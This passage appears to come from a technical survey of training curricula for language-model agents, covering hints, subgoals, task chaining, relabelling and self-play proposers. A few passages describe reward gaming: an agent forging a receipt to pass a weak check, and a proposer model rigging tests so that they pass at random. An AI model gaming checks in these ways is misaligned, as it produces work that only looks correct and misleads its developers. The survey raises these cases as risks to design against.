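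Setlur and colleagues removed the need for an outside expert. They sampled from the model until it produced one correct solution to each of 1,000 hard problems. They then trained the model from points between 40% and 80% of the way through those solutions, alongside the original problems. The sampling takes a lot of computation, but a developer may already have such solutions from earlier training runs. Even counting the sampling, the method needed about half the computation of the best alternative to reach the same score.

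| Study | Model | Compared with | Scored on | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amani and colleagues | Llama 3, 3B | Imitating the same solutions, then reinforcement learning | Paired school problems | 6.5 |
| Li and colleagues | Nemotron-1.5B | Same problems, no hints | Five competition sets | 2.8 |
| Qu and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Same problems, no hints | Training problems, best of 16 attempts | 9.6 |
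| Setlur and colleagues | Llama 3.1, 8B | Imitating the same solutions, then reinforcement learning | Training problems | about 45 |
| Zhu and Han | Qwen3-1.7B | Ordinary training on 2,000 mixed problems | Nine test sets | 3.0 |

The two large gains at the hard end are on problems the models had trained on, so they measure how well the method overcomes the lack of signal, and only partly how much the models improved at mathematics. Gains on new problems are mostly smaller, though Zhu and Han got theirs by training on just 128 problems, all of which the model had previously failed every time. The curriculum raised the average by 10.5 points over the untrained model, while imitating full solutions to the same problems raised it by 3.

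Qu and colleagues also measured how adding easy problems affects learning on hard ones. Trained without hints on 256 hard problems alone, the model solved 13.6% of them per attempt. Adding 256 easy problems lowered this to 8.2%, and adding about 1,000 lowered it to 2.2%. With hints on the hard problems, the model trained on the largest mixture solved 14.0%. So a curriculum that relies on easier problems to teach the skills for harder ones can lower the solve rate on the hard ones, while an easier start on the hard problems themselves kept it about as high as training on them alone without hints.

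The technique does not help when the model can already do the task. Amani and colleagues saw no benefit for an instruction-trained Llama model on a standard set of mathematics problems. The model solved nearly all of them within a few hundred rounds of ordinary training.

### Why practice with help carries over

It isn't obvious that starting the agent partway through a task should work. Training updates the model only on what it writes itself, so the model never learns to write the revealed part.

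Qu and colleagues explain the transfer by *stitching*. Once the model can finish reliably from some intermediate state, an attempt from the beginning only has to reach that state or one like it. Models that reason at length make this easier because they often revisit earlier steps, so they practise near the beginning of the problem even when they start from the middle. To test this, Qu and colleagues told the model not to restate or rework any of the partial solution. It then did better with the partial solution and worse without it, as the explanation predicts.

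Setlur and colleagues think that stitching is only part of the explanation. They trained a model exclusively from partway points and measured its accuracy from every other point, including the beginning. Accuracy improved first near the practised points and then progressively closer to the beginning. They attribute this to shared parameters, which let a change in how the model reasons after a hint also change how it reasons without one. On one problem, most of the revealed openings mentioned a particular theorem. During training, the model gradually abandoned that theorem for another approach, both when it started from those openings and when it started from the beginning. This is hard to explain if the model was merely learning to reach the revealed states. But the finding rests on keyword counts in a couple of problems, and both mechanisms may well be at work.

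### Dependence on the hint

In the instruction experiment by Qu and colleagues, a small change of wording raised the solve rate with hints and lowered the solve rate without them. A developer who watched only the average training reward would have mistaken this for progress. Developers have to track the two rates separately, and a widening gap between them is the sign that the model is learning to use hints instead of to do the task.

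The usual precaution is to give no help on some attempts throughout training. Qu and colleagues gave no help on half of the practice problems, and Setlur and colleagues gave none on a quarter. Zhu and Han's rule led to more unhelped practice than AdaBack and a higher average score (47.3% against 45.8%). Li and colleagues saw no gain from adding a final stage without hints, but their quarter-length hints had barely changed the difficulty of the problems, so the model had in effect already been practising without help for most of its training.

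### Loss of exploration

A model that always starts from a correct partial solution may stop trying other approaches. One measure of this is *entropy*, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next words and low when it is nearly certain of each one. Li and colleagues saw entropy begin to fall after about 100 steps of training with half of each solution revealed, so they switched to revealing a quarter. When they kept the longer hints for all 2,000 steps, the final average was 60.3%, no better than training without hints.

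Another measure is the share of problems that the model solves at least once in a large number of attempts. If training has narrowed the model to a few approaches, this share stalls or falls even as the success rate of a single attempt rises. Fu and colleagues cite this narrowing as a risk of putting partial solutions in the prompt, but Zhu and Han found that their curriculum raised the share. On 90 competition problems with 256 attempts each, it was 57.8% for the untrained model, 60.0% after ordinary training and 70.0% after training with their curriculum. In the experiments of Setlur and colleagues, imitating the solutions before reinforcement learning made entropy collapse, while training from partway points preserved most of it. The danger seems to come more from copying solutions, or from hints that reveal too much for too long, than from starting partway.

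### Starting points the agent would never reach

Practicing from the middle of a solution doesn't help an agent that never reaches a similar point by itself. Salimans and Chen report that their agent could generally not reproduce the exact situations in the recording, so it had to treat similar situations alike. This worked in Montezuma's Revenge but much less well in Gravitar and Pitfall. Even in Montezuma's Revenge, the score fell from 74,500 to about 10,000 when the experimenters made the game repeat the agent's previous action a quarter of the time.

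Setlur and colleagues give a condition under which the added starting points can't pull training away from the real objective. The solutions must be correct, and some single best policy that the network can represent must produce all of them. Human-written solutions may well violate this condition. For example, an engineer who already knows the cause of a fault may open the right file at once, and an agent that takes over from there gets no practice at searching for that file.

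When this failure occurs, the solve rate stays high for late cuts but collapses once the cut moves earlier than a particular point. The solve rate should therefore be measured from a range of cuts, as Setlur and colleagues did. When they trained only from very late points, accuracy on problems started from the beginning rose slowly, with measurable gains by 800 steps. Solutions written by a Qwen model worked about as well for training a Llama model as the Llama model's own solutions. At least for mathematics in text, then, the starting points can be fairly unlike what the model would write itself.

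### Environments that cannot be reset

Florensa and colleagues assumed that they could put the robot into any state, and that random actions could lead from the goal back to the starting points. Both assumptions are reasonable in a simulator, but they are often harder to meet in an AI agent's environment. A developer can copy a code repository with everything installed in it, but can't unsend an email or return a live website to an earlier state.

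A partial restore is perhaps worse than none, because the agent trains in a situation that doesn't match its history. For example, the transcript might include a command that started a server, but the server isn't running on the restored machine. The agent would then fail even from the starting points closest to the end of the task, which should be the easiest. A developer can test for such mismatches before training by replaying the rest of the solved example from the restored state and checking that it still passes the verifier.

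The five language-model studies started from passages of text that a developer can paste into a prompt, so none of them had to restore files on a machine. A partial transcript of a software repair is a valid starting point only if the files on the machine match it. Li and colleagues suggest software engineering and other agent tasks as a next step, and Zhu and Han note that they haven't tried their curriculum on tasks with tools and actions.

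## Turning subgoals into training tasks of their own

A reverse curriculum starts from a solved example of the hard task. Without one, a developer can build new tasks around the hard task, each with its own starting state, instruction and check. The agent gets a reward of 1 on a new task if it passes that task's check, and the scoring rule for the hard task doesn't change. Since only the mix of training tasks changes, the best behaviour on the hard task stays the same under fairly mild conditions, provided that task remains in the mix.

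Suppose an agent has to file the expenses for a business trip to Lisbon. It must find four receipts in euros in the traveller's inbox, convert each amount into pounds at that day's rate, enter it under the right category, attach the receipt and submit the claim. A program compares the submitted record with the correct one and returns 1 only if every field matches. A developer could make practice tasks for this agent in four ways.

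| Method | Starts from | New task | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split | The full claim | Save the four receipts in a folder | The folder holds those four files |
| Simplify | The full claim | File a claim with one receipt, in pounds | The submitted record is correct |
| Chain | Short tasks the agent can already do | Find the hotel bill, convert it, subtract it from the travel budget and report what is left | The reported sum is correct |
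| Relabel | A failed attempt that left a draft with three receipts | Save a draft with those three receipts | The draft holds exactly those three |

An agent that saves the four receipts gets a reward of 1 if saving them was its task, but no reward for that work if its task was the full claim.

### Splitting a problem into parts

Splitting a task into subgoals works best where a program can check every part, as in formal mathematics. The checker for the proof language Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows. Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, used Lean to make training data from theorems that a 7-billion-parameter prover had failed to prove whole.

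DeepSeek-V3, a large general-purpose model, first reasons about the theorem in ordinary language. It then writes a proof sketch in Lean. The sketch is a series of intermediate statements, or *lemmas*, each with a placeholder for its proof. The small prover attempts the lemmas one at a time and may assume the earlier ones. If it proves them all, its proofs replace the placeholders to complete the proof of the original theorem.

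Before reinforcement learning starts, the final model learns to imitate a few hundred complete proofs, each paired with DeepSeek-V3's reasoning. The lemmas also become practice theorems, in one version that assumes the earlier lemmas and a harder version that doesn't. In each round of group-relative reinforcement learning, the model attempts each of 256 theorems 32 times and receives a reward of 1 for each proof that Lean accepts.

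The resulting 7-billion-parameter model proved 75.6% of the test problems in MiniF2F, a benchmark drawn largely from school mathematics and competitions, with 32 attempts at each. A Kimina prover of the same size, the strongest comparable model at the time, proved 63.1%. The largest DeepSeek model, with 671 billion parameters, proved 82.4%. These comparisons are good evidence for the whole training recipe, but they are weak evidence of how much splitting into lemmas contributed, because the rival models differ in many other ways and no comparison removes the lemmas while keeping the rest of the training.

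The recipe also departs from a fixed final reward early in training, when it penalizes proofs that leave out the planned lemmas. Ren and colleagues added this penalty because the model's proofs often ignored the lemmas, and they report that it improved accuracy, especially on complex theorems. While the penalty applied, a correct proof by a shorter route could score lower than one that followed the plan.

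If a lemma in the sketch is false, Lean will not accept a proof of it, so it can't become a success in the training data. The prover wastes its attempts, and the developer can't tell whether the lemma is false or just too hard. A later lemma that assumes the false one causes more trouble, because the prover may prove it correctly even though the result is useless for the original theorem. Ren and colleagues removed these cases by building demonstrations only from sketches in which the prover had proved every lemma. But if the prover has a 90% chance of proving each of six lemmas, only about 53% of sound sketches pass this filter.

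For the expense claim, a large model could plan the parts (saving the receipts, converting the amounts, entering them and submitting the claim), and a smaller agent could carry them out. The developer would then replay all the actions in order from the original start. Expense claims have no equivalent of Lean to ensure that the parts fit together, so every part can pass its own check and the whole claim can still be wrong. For instance, if a hotel bill includes breakfast and the agent enters the full bill in one part and the breakfast receipt in another, each entry matches its receipt but the claim charges for breakfast twice. The developer therefore has to run the full claim's verifier on the combined record before using it as a demonstration.

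A false subgoal is also more dangerous here than in Lean. The planning model might generate a subgoal to find the receipt for an airport train that the traveller never took. If the check only tests for a file with the right name, the agent can pass by forging a receipt, and training will reinforce this. A task gate can prevent this by admitting a subgoal only after someone has completed it once and confirmed that the receipt came from the inbox.

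### Writing simpler variants

*LADDER* (Simonds and Yoshiyama, 2025) trains a model to solve hard integrals by having it practice on simpler variants. The model writes easier versions of a hard integral, then easier versions of those, until it has a tree that runs from the target down to problems it can solve. It then trains on the tree by reinforcement learning. A program checks each answer by numerical integration, so nobody has to supply solutions to the variants.

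According to *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof first learned from millions of problems that software had translated into formal statements. When it meets an especially hard problem, it generates millions of variants of that problem and learns from them before it answers. Lean checks its proofs. Google DeepMind (2024) announced that AlphaProof and a separate geometry system had together solved four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. That result reflects both systems and all their training, so it doesn't show how much the variants helped.

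Numerical integration and Lean can each check any problem of their kind, so new variants don't need a new checker. The same can be true of the expense claim. A developer who generates the receipts already knows what the correct record should contain, so one comparison program can check a claim with a single receipt in pounds, then one in euros, then several. However, simpler variants can leave out skills that the full task requires. An agent that practises only on claims in pounds, for example, may never look up an exchange rate.

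It would help to know in advance which variants are worth practising. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Asking the Right Questions*, studied easier related problems under the name *stepping stones*. One model writes a stone, a solver answers it, and the solver then attempts the target with the stone and its answer in the prompt. The score of a stone z for a target x is

S(z, x) = E[ R(x, y) ],

where y is the solver's answer to x after it has worked on z. The score is therefore the solver's solve rate on the target with the stone's help, averaged over many attempts.

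On 100 competition problems, the open model GPT-OSS-120B solved 69.8% by itself and 72.8% with a stone. Some stones helped a great deal, while others made the solver do worse than it did alone. When Hu and colleagues picked the best stones, the gain averaged 13% across three sets of problems, and these stones helped other solvers too. But picking them required the correct answers to the target problems. The method also treats the answers to the stones as correct without checking them. Most of these experiments gave the solver stones as help while it worked on a problem, and trained the model that writes the stones rather than the solver.

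Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) found in *Simplify, Agree, Distill* that the stones that raise the solve rate most are not the best training material. They used *self-distillation*, in which one model acts as both student and teacher. The student sees only the problem and writes an attempt. The teacher, a frozen copy of the same model, also sees some extra text, normally a correct solution. At each word of the student's attempt, the teacher gives its own probabilities for the next word, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. This training uses no terminal reward. Chen and colleagues replaced the correct solution with the model's own worked solutions to one or two stones.

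The stones had no answer key, so the filter relied on agreement among the model's own answers. The model attempted each stone eight times, and a stone passed only if at least six attempts agreed. The agreement also had to be higher than on the original problem, and the answer had to be different, because a stone with the same answer is usually the original problem reworded. Claude Opus 5 judged 78% of the stones kept by the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to be well posed and correctly answered, compared with 27% of those the filter rejected.

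Chen and colleagues averaged accuracy over five sets of mathematics problems. Without long reasoning, the 4-billion-parameter model rose from 41.0% to 54.2% and the 8-billion one from 43.6% to 66.3%. When the teacher saw a correct solution instead of the stones, with everything else the same, the students scored 9.3 and 13.0 points lower. When the models reasoned at length, the stones' advantage nearly disappeared, and scores with the different kinds of extra text were within about half a point of one another. All these scores come from the best checkpoint for each test set, which inflates them somewhat.

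The student learned most from the teacher with the stones, which is surprising given the teacher's own results. When Chen and colleagues had the 4-billion-parameter teacher attempt 804 of the problems itself, it solved 46% without extra text, barely more with stones, and most of them when given a solution to the problem. They suggest that a teacher with the solution favours words that follow that solution, which the student can't see, whereas worked examples help the teacher judge the steps the student is taking. This is plausible, though they didn't test it directly.

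A developer therefore can't assume that the set of stones that raises the solve rate most will also train the best student. At least for self-distillation, finding the best set requires training a student with each one and testing it on the target problems without help. Neither study gave the solver the stones as tasks with their own reward, so it remains open whether the solve rate is a better guide for that kind of training.

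### Chaining short tasks into long ones

Short tasks with reliable checks are plentiful, and a developer can join them into longer ones. Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *h1*, did this with GSM8K, a large set of school mathematics problems. Each answer feeds into the next problem:

yⱼ = fⱼ(xⱼ), xⱼ₊₁ = φⱼ(yⱼ)

Here fⱼ is the j-th problem, xⱼ is its input number, and yⱼ is its answer. The function φⱼ makes a simple adjustment to the answer, such as multiplying it by 10, so that it is a sensible input for the next problem.

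In one example, a babysitter earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes, so she earns $10. A girl wants a wallet that costs ten times that amount. She has half the money and her relatives give her $45, so she needs $5 more. That 5 becomes the number of pages in a letter that a man writes to each of two friends twice a week, which makes 1,040 pages a year. The model receives all three problems at once and earns a reward only for the last number. The developer already has the solution to each short problem and can use them to calculate the correct final answer.

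Motwani and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on single problems for 200 steps, then on chains of two for another 200, and so on up to chains of five. The other runs in the table used the same amount of computation. The figures are the percentage of test chains with a correct final answer.

| Training | 1 problem | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8 | 35.1 | 20.1 | 6.7 | 3.6 |
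| Single problems only | 86.8 | 37.1 | 21.4 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
| Chains of five only | 82.7 | 43.4 | 20.4 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| All lengths mixed | 82.8 | 12.7 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| One to five, in order | 86.0 | 58.5 | 36.4 | 18.8 | 9.8 |

In the first row, the model solved 82.8% of single problems. If the steps were independent, it should have solved about 69% of pairs, but it solved 35%. Motwani and colleagues conclude that a chain needs skills that single problems don't exercise, such as keeping track of earlier results. The second row supports this conclusion, since more practice on single problems improved results on single problems but barely changed results on chains. An agent can therefore master every part of a hard task and still fail at the whole.

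The run on mixed lengths fell from 35% to 13% on pairs. A shortage of successes would explain a lack of progress but not a decline, so something else probably went wrong. The table is therefore better evidence for training in order than against mixing lengths.

Like a reverse curriculum, training on progressively longer chains avoids exponential growth in the number of rollouts needed. Motwani and colleagues show mathematically that, in their model, this sequence of tasks with terminal rewards reduces the number of rollouts as much as rewarding every correct step would. The analysis assumes that each position in the chain has its own parameters, which isn't true of a language model.

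Some of the improvement carried over to problems that had not been chained together. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, accuracy rose from 5.1% to 10.5%, compared with 6.9% after ordinary reinforcement learning on single GSM8K problems. Accuracy also rose from 22.9% to 47.1% on logic puzzles, but fell slightly on geometry puzzles, from 3.7% to 2.6%.

Chaining is less tidy for agents, because the result of one task is a changed computer instead of a number. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSynth*, therefore build a chain by carrying it out on a simulated desktop:

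1. A language model invents a short task for an imagined user, such as finding a college's academic calendar online.
2. An agent attempts it in at most ten steps.
3. A judge looks at the screenshots and decides whether the task is done. If only part of it is, another model rewrites the description to match what the agent achieved.
4. The first model proposes a follow-up task that starts from the current screen, and the cycle repeats.
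5. A last model summarises the whole sequence as a single instruction.

In their example, the six short tasks become one instruction to find the date of a graduation ceremony, put it in a calendar with a note, and set a reminder for the day before. An agent that receives only this instruction has to work out the intermediate steps itself, even though the pipeline never had to plan more than one short task ahead. Each task cost about $0.60 to make.

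For comparison, Xie and colleagues asked the same model directly for tasks of 20 to 30 actions, and the pipeline's agent could complete only 11% of them. An agent built on GPT-5.1 solved 48% of those completed tasks, so they were fairly easy. With six chained subtasks, 52% of the tasks came with a complete solution, and the GPT-5.1 agent solved only 14%. These figures measure how hard the tasks are, and Xie and colleagues don't report what an agent learns from training on them.

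The weakness of this pipeline is its judge, which agreed with human reviewers on 88% of a sample but also accepted 12% of deliberate near misses, such as a file with an almost correct name. In an expense claim, a near miss would be a wrong amount of money. A program that checks the submitted record is safer, and it is easy to write when the developer knows from the pipeline's own run what the record should contain.

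Human reviewers found that in about one task in ten, the subtasks didn't follow sensibly from one another. A sequence of unrelated subtasks can be long without being hard in the way a developer wants. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) distinguishes length from depth for tasks in a computer terminal. Its method also has an agent carry out each segment before writing the next, and then measures the depth of the finished task, whereas benchmarks for long tasks usually report human working time or the number of steps. A chain of expense tasks has some depth if the last result depends on all the others. For example, the travel budget left after the hotel bill is correct only if the agent found the right bill and converted it properly.

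### Relabelling a failure as a success

The other methods produce tasks before the agent tries them. Relabelling takes a failed attempt and replaces its goal with what the agent achieved. Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced this in 2017 as *hindsight experience replay*. If a robot was supposed to push a block to one spot but pushed it to another, the attempt becomes a successful demonstration of pushing the block to the second spot. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) states that the method needs a reward of 0 or 1 for every goal and a function that maps each state to the one goal it fulfils. Any failed rollout can then become a success for the goal that its final state fulfils.

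The second requirement is hard to meet when goals are sentences. *Distilling Internet-Scale Vision-Language Models into Embodied Agents* (2023) gives the example of a robot that has lifted a banana. "Lift a banana" and "Lift something yellow" both describe its success, but no formula turns the state into either sentence, so a person or a model has to write the description. For language-model agents, another model usually does this. In *Spinning Straw into Gold*, a language model reads each finished attempt and lists all the goals the agent actually reached. The agent then learns by imitating the attempt, relabeled with those goals.

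Imitation is useful here because group-relative training adjusts the probabilities of actions that the policy has just chosen in response to a particular prompt. Relabelling changes the prompt, and the policy might have chosen quite different actions if it had seen the new one, so the usual update isn't valid without a correction. Relabelling can still be part of reinforcement learning. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method for models that control robots from camera images and spoken or written instructions. The method takes the policy's failed attempts at a task it can't yet solve and trains the policy on the tasks those attempts did accomplish, so that the progress carries over to the original task.

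In the expense claim task, an agent that found three of the four receipts and saved a draft has failed the original task, but it has succeeded at saving a draft with those three receipts, and a program can confirm that. The description of what the agent did has to be complete, though. If the agent submitted a claim with the taxi fare entered twice, and the relabelling model described this as "submit a claim for the Lisbon trip", the agent would learn that a claim with a duplicate is a good response to an ordinary request. If the description mentioned the duplicate, the training would be harmless but nearly useless, because nobody will ask for that.

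AgentSynth shows that relabelling can produce odd goals. In one of its example tasks, the agent must find the date of a graduation and then scroll the calendar back from March 2025 to June 2024 to prepare for adding it. The ceremony was in May 2024, so the scrolling stops a month short. The agent may well have reached its ten-step limit at that point, and the rewritten description may simply record how far it got.

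How much harm do pointless goals do? Lei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *State2State*, provide the best evidence, because almost all their goals are pointless. Their method is a relative of relabelling that uses random exploration in place of failed attempts:

1. A program takes random actions in a text-based simulated world and records what the world displays after each one.
2. It discards error messages and the like, then replays each exploration three times and keeps only the displays that come up every time.
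3. A language-model agent starts from the same initial state with one of these displays as its target.
4. It earns 1 if the world's display matches the target text exactly at some point, and 0 otherwise.

Group-relative training works without any correction because the agent makes fresh attempts with the new goal in its prompt. One target includes the text "You dunk the flower pot 9 in the flower pot 5". Another is an inventory in which a light bulb is wired to a door and a drain. Neither outcome is useful in itself, but to reach them the agent has to find the objects and learn what its actions do.

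Lei and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen3 in ALFWorld, which simulates a household, and ScienceWorld, which simulates school science experiments. The table gives the percentage success rate on the ordinary human-written tasks.

| Model and world | Untrained | Random targets only | Ordinary tasks only | Random targets, then ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, ALFWorld | 33.5 | 44.9 | 86.1 | 92.0 |
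| 8B, ALFWorld | 75.2 | 77.2 | 92.4 | 97.5 |
| 4B, ScienceWorld | 23.6 | 21.0 | 49.6 | 55.5 |
| 8B, ScienceWorld | 31.5 | 33.1 | 52.1 | 56.0 |

Training on random targets alone did little in three of the four cases, and it made the smaller model slightly worse at ScienceWorld. Training on them before ordinary tasks helped every time, by 4 to 6 points. The prepared models' 80 extra training steps are unlikely to explain the whole gain. In a separate test, one model trained on random targets in ScienceWorld and another trained for the same number of steps on ordinary ScienceWorld tasks. After further training in ALFWorld, the first model scored 89.4% there and the second scored 86.9%, compared with 86.1% for a model with no preparation.

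Lei and colleagues also tried targets from a capable language model's exploration, which should be closer to what people want. These helped less than random targets. In ScienceWorld, the smaller model scored 52.6% with them and 55.5% with random ones. Lei and colleagues attribute the difference to the narrower range of situations that the language model visited. Practising on arbitrary goals seems to help an agent learn how a world works, as long as training on the real tasks follows. This evidence comes from two small text worlds where actions have no real consequences, whereas random exploration in a live expense system would submit real claims.

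Exact matching also limits where the method works. A screen that shows the current time would never recur exactly, so the replay test would reject it. An expense system has many such details, so a developer would have to specify which parts of the screen must match.

### When the easy parts crowd out the hard one

All four methods can produce far more easy tasks than hard ones. If a theorem splits into six lemmas and each becomes two practice theorems, the original is one task in 13. If the model solves the practice theorems half the time and the original one time in 64, only about 1% of the groups of eight attempts that give any training signal are for the original. Many training systems, including that of Lei and colleagues, discard groups that give no signal. A developer who wants a fixed share of practice on the target therefore has to measure that share among the groups that remain.

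Crowding matters because progress on easy problems can hinder progress on hard ones, as Qu and colleagues saw when they mixed the two without hints. Training on chains in order of length avoids this, since every chain of five includes the work of a chain of two. The same isn't true of lemmas and simplified claims, so they need to leave the mix once the model can do them. Ren and colleagues did something similar in an early stage of training, when the prover attempted only problems it had not proved in earlier rounds. When a model writes its own variants, some systems add a second model to score how relevant each one is to the target.

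No mix helps if the difficulty is concentrated in one part. The example of a task with six subgoals assumed even odds at each, but real tasks are seldom so uniform. Suppose the agent completes each of five parts of the expense claim 95% of the time, but the sixth, matching a faded receipt to one of two card payments, only 2% of the time. It then completes the whole claim about 1.5% of the time, and 12% of groups of eight attempts contain a success. Splitting the claim yields five tasks from which the agent has little left to learn and one that gives a signal in 15% of its groups, hardly better than the full claim. The developer would have to split the matching itself into smaller steps, or write easier versions of it with clearer receipts and payments that differ more.

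## Self-play between a model that sets tasks and one that solves them

A developer can have a model write easier versions of a hard step, such as matching a faded receipt to a card payment. As the agent improves, these versions become too easy and the model has to write harder ones. Self-play automates this adjustment by also training the model that writes the tasks, with a reward that depends on how the agent does on them.

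For the expense claim, one round could run as follows:

1. The *proposer* writes a task and its check. It might invent an inbox with five receipts, an instruction to file them, and the record that a correct claim should produce.
2. A task gate tests whether the task is valid. It could submit the proposer's own record and confirm that the check returns 1, then submit an empty claim and confirm that it returns 0.
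3. The *solver* attempts the task several times, say eight.
4. The verifier scores each attempt, and the solver learns from the scores by group-relative training.
5. The proposer earns a reward that depends on how many of the eight attempts succeeded.

The solver can still be rewarded only for the final result, receiving 1 if the finished claim passes the check and nothing for finding receipts along the way. The proposer's reward depends on how often the solver succeeds, and it affects the solver only by changing which tasks it trains on. If all eight attempts at a task succeed, the solver receives 1 for each and the proposer receives nothing.

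One network often plays both roles with different prompts, although R-Zero, for example, trains two separate copies of a model.

### Alice, Bob and the difference from Go

Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, called the proposer Alice and the solver Bob. Alice acts in an environment for a while and stops, and Bob has to undo what Alice did. In environments that allow a reset, Bob instead starts where Alice started and has to reach the state where Alice stopped. If Alice takes t_A steps and Bob takes t_B, their rewards are

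R_A = c · max(0, t_B − t_A), R_B = −c · t_B,

where c only sets the scale. If Bob runs out of time, t_B counts as the step limit minus t_A. With a limit of 80 steps, a 10-step task that Bob fails earns Alice 60c, while a 30-step task that Bob fails earns only 20c. Alice therefore does best with the shortest task that Bob can't yet do.

In most of the experiments, these rounds alternated with rounds in which Bob worked alone on a target task and earned that task's reward. A toy experiment in a corridor of 25 positions shows why Alice needs training too. An Alice that moved at random helped Bob at first but later held Bob back, because random steps rarely lead far from the start and Bob never had to travel far. A trained Alice began with equally easy tasks and moved on to harder ones.

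*Asymmetric self-play for automatic goal discovery in robotic manipulation* (Plappert, Sampedro and colleagues at OpenAI, 2021) scaled this up to a simulated robot arm. Alice moves objects around a table, and their final arrangement becomes Bob's goal. Alice earns 5 if Bob fails and 0 if Bob succeeds, plus 1 for any valid goal. Bob earns 5 for completing the arrangement. Bob also earns 1 for putting an object in place and loses 1 for moving it away again, so the reward isn't purely terminal. These smaller rewards work like potential-based shaping, except that their net total isn't deducted at the end.

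In experiments with one or two blocks, Bob learned to push, flip, pick up and stack them, although training included none of the designers' test tasks. Agents trained directly on those tasks with hand-designed curricula never learned to pick up or stack. But when Bob failed to reach a goal, Bob also learned to imitate the moves Alice had used to reach it. Without this imitation, Bob failed at every test task.

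Self-play is better known from two-player games such as Go, where both players follow rules that neither can change and winning is the skill the developer wants. An opponent that improves at the same pace also keeps the difficulty about right without anyone setting it. Alice and Bob, by contrast, have different jobs, and Alice chooses what Bob practises.

In theory, this can still work in simple environments. Sukhbaatar and colleagues show that in a finite environment without randomness, if Alice and Bob have reached an equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing strategy alone, Bob must know the quickest route between any two states. If Bob were slower than Alice on a task she sets, he could improve by taking the quickest route. If he were slow on a task she never sets, she could earn more by setting it.

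This argument relies on Alice having to carry out each task before setting it. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2026) points out that a proposer that writes tasks and checks as code has more freedom. It could write a test that passes at random 20% of the time. The solve rate would then be 20% whatever the solver did, which could earn the proposer its highest reward while the solver learned nothing. Requiring repeatable tests doesn't fully prevent this, because a test can calculate its "random" result from the text of the solver's code. Even without rigging tests, a proposer could keep setting multiplications with ever more digits, which would stay difficult forever but teach only multiplication.

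A developer can hope that more self-play in Go will bring stronger play, but when one model proposes tasks for another to solve, improving the proposer may harm the solver. Wei and colleagues recommend limiting how far the proposer moves from its original instructions and grounding its tasks in large amounts of varied real data.

### Rewarding the proposer for useful difficulty

Let p be the solver's success rate on a new task. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the proposer a reward of 1 − p if the solver succeeds on some attempts but not all, and 0 otherwise. *Skill Self-Play* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives it a reward of 1 − |2p − 1| for valid tasks.

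| Solve rate p | 1 − p | 1 − \|2p − 1\| |
|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.25 |

The 1 − p reward favours tasks that the solver can solve, but only rarely. A task solved once in eight attempts receives seven times the reward of one solved seven times in eight. The other formula favours tasks solved about half the time and treats very hard and very easy tasks alike.

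*GenEnv* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) argues for tasks that the solver has an even chance of solving. It shows that, with a reward of 0 or 1 and the solve rate p as the baseline, the expected squared size of the training update is roughly proportional to p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 1/2. Its reward for the proposer is a bell curve that peaks at the same solve rate. However, the size of an update doesn't show whether the solver is learning anything useful. A rare success on a hard task may be worth more than another success on a familiar one.

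In practice, the two formulas are closer than the table suggests, because the proposer's reward rests on a small sample. With eight attempts, a task with a true solve rate of 1% produces no success 92% of the time and usually earns 0. Averaged over the possible samples, the 1 − p reward becomes

(1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸,

which peaks at a solve rate of about 0.26. The proposer gains nothing by aiming for tasks that are almost impossible.

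A more serious weakness is that both formulas measure only difficulty. Suppose the proposer asks which of two identical receipts the traveller threw away, and records an arbitrary answer. A solver that guesses will be right half the time, so the task earns the full reward of 1 under the second formula, even though the solver can never learn anything from it.

Huang and colleagues therefore reward the proposer only for tasks that have the right format, pass checks written for their type, and have a recorded answer that matches the solver's most common answer. The last condition filters out many wrong answer keys, but the question about the receipts would still meet it nearly half the time if the solver guessed evenly. The condition also excludes sound tasks on which the solver's most common answer is wrong, and some of these may be the tasks most worth practising.

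*CompassPlay*, from September 2026, rewards the proposer for tasks that would push the solver's parameters in a useful direction if the solver trained on them. The solver still has to succeed on some attempts and fail on others, but beyond that the reward doesn't depend on the solve rate.

Let L_ref be the solver's average loss on a set of reference problems with known solutions. The loss is low when the solver gives those solutions a high probability. Let g be the gradient of the solver's loss on the candidate task, paired with a verified solution, and let g_ref be the gradient of L_ref. A small training step of size η on the candidate task lowers the reference loss by approximately

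L_ref(θ) − L_ref(θ − ηg) ≈ η (g · g_ref).

The proposer's reward is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients:

r = (g · g_ref) / (‖g‖ ‖g_ref‖).

It is 1 if the task and the reference problems push the parameters in the same direction, 0 if the directions are unrelated, and negative if learning the task would make the solver worse on the reference problems.

Dividing by the lengths can change which task scores higher. If the reference gradient is (1, 0) and two tasks have gradients (3, 4) and (2, 0), the product g · g_ref is 3 for the first task and 2 for the second, but the cosines are 0.6 and 1. The first task has the higher product because its gradient is longer, even though the larger component of that gradient is perpendicular to the reference. In a pair of single training runs, *CompassPlay* reports that the cosine gave higher accuracy than the product, by 2.3 points on coding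 and 3.0 on mathematics.

### Absolute Zero and puzzles about programs

The system in *Absolute Zero* builds every task from a short program, an input and an output. Take a program that doubles a number and adds 3, with input 4 and output 11. The solver might have to do any of these:

- predict the output 11 from the program and the input;
- find an input that makes the program return 11;
- write the program from examples of inputs and outputs and a short description.

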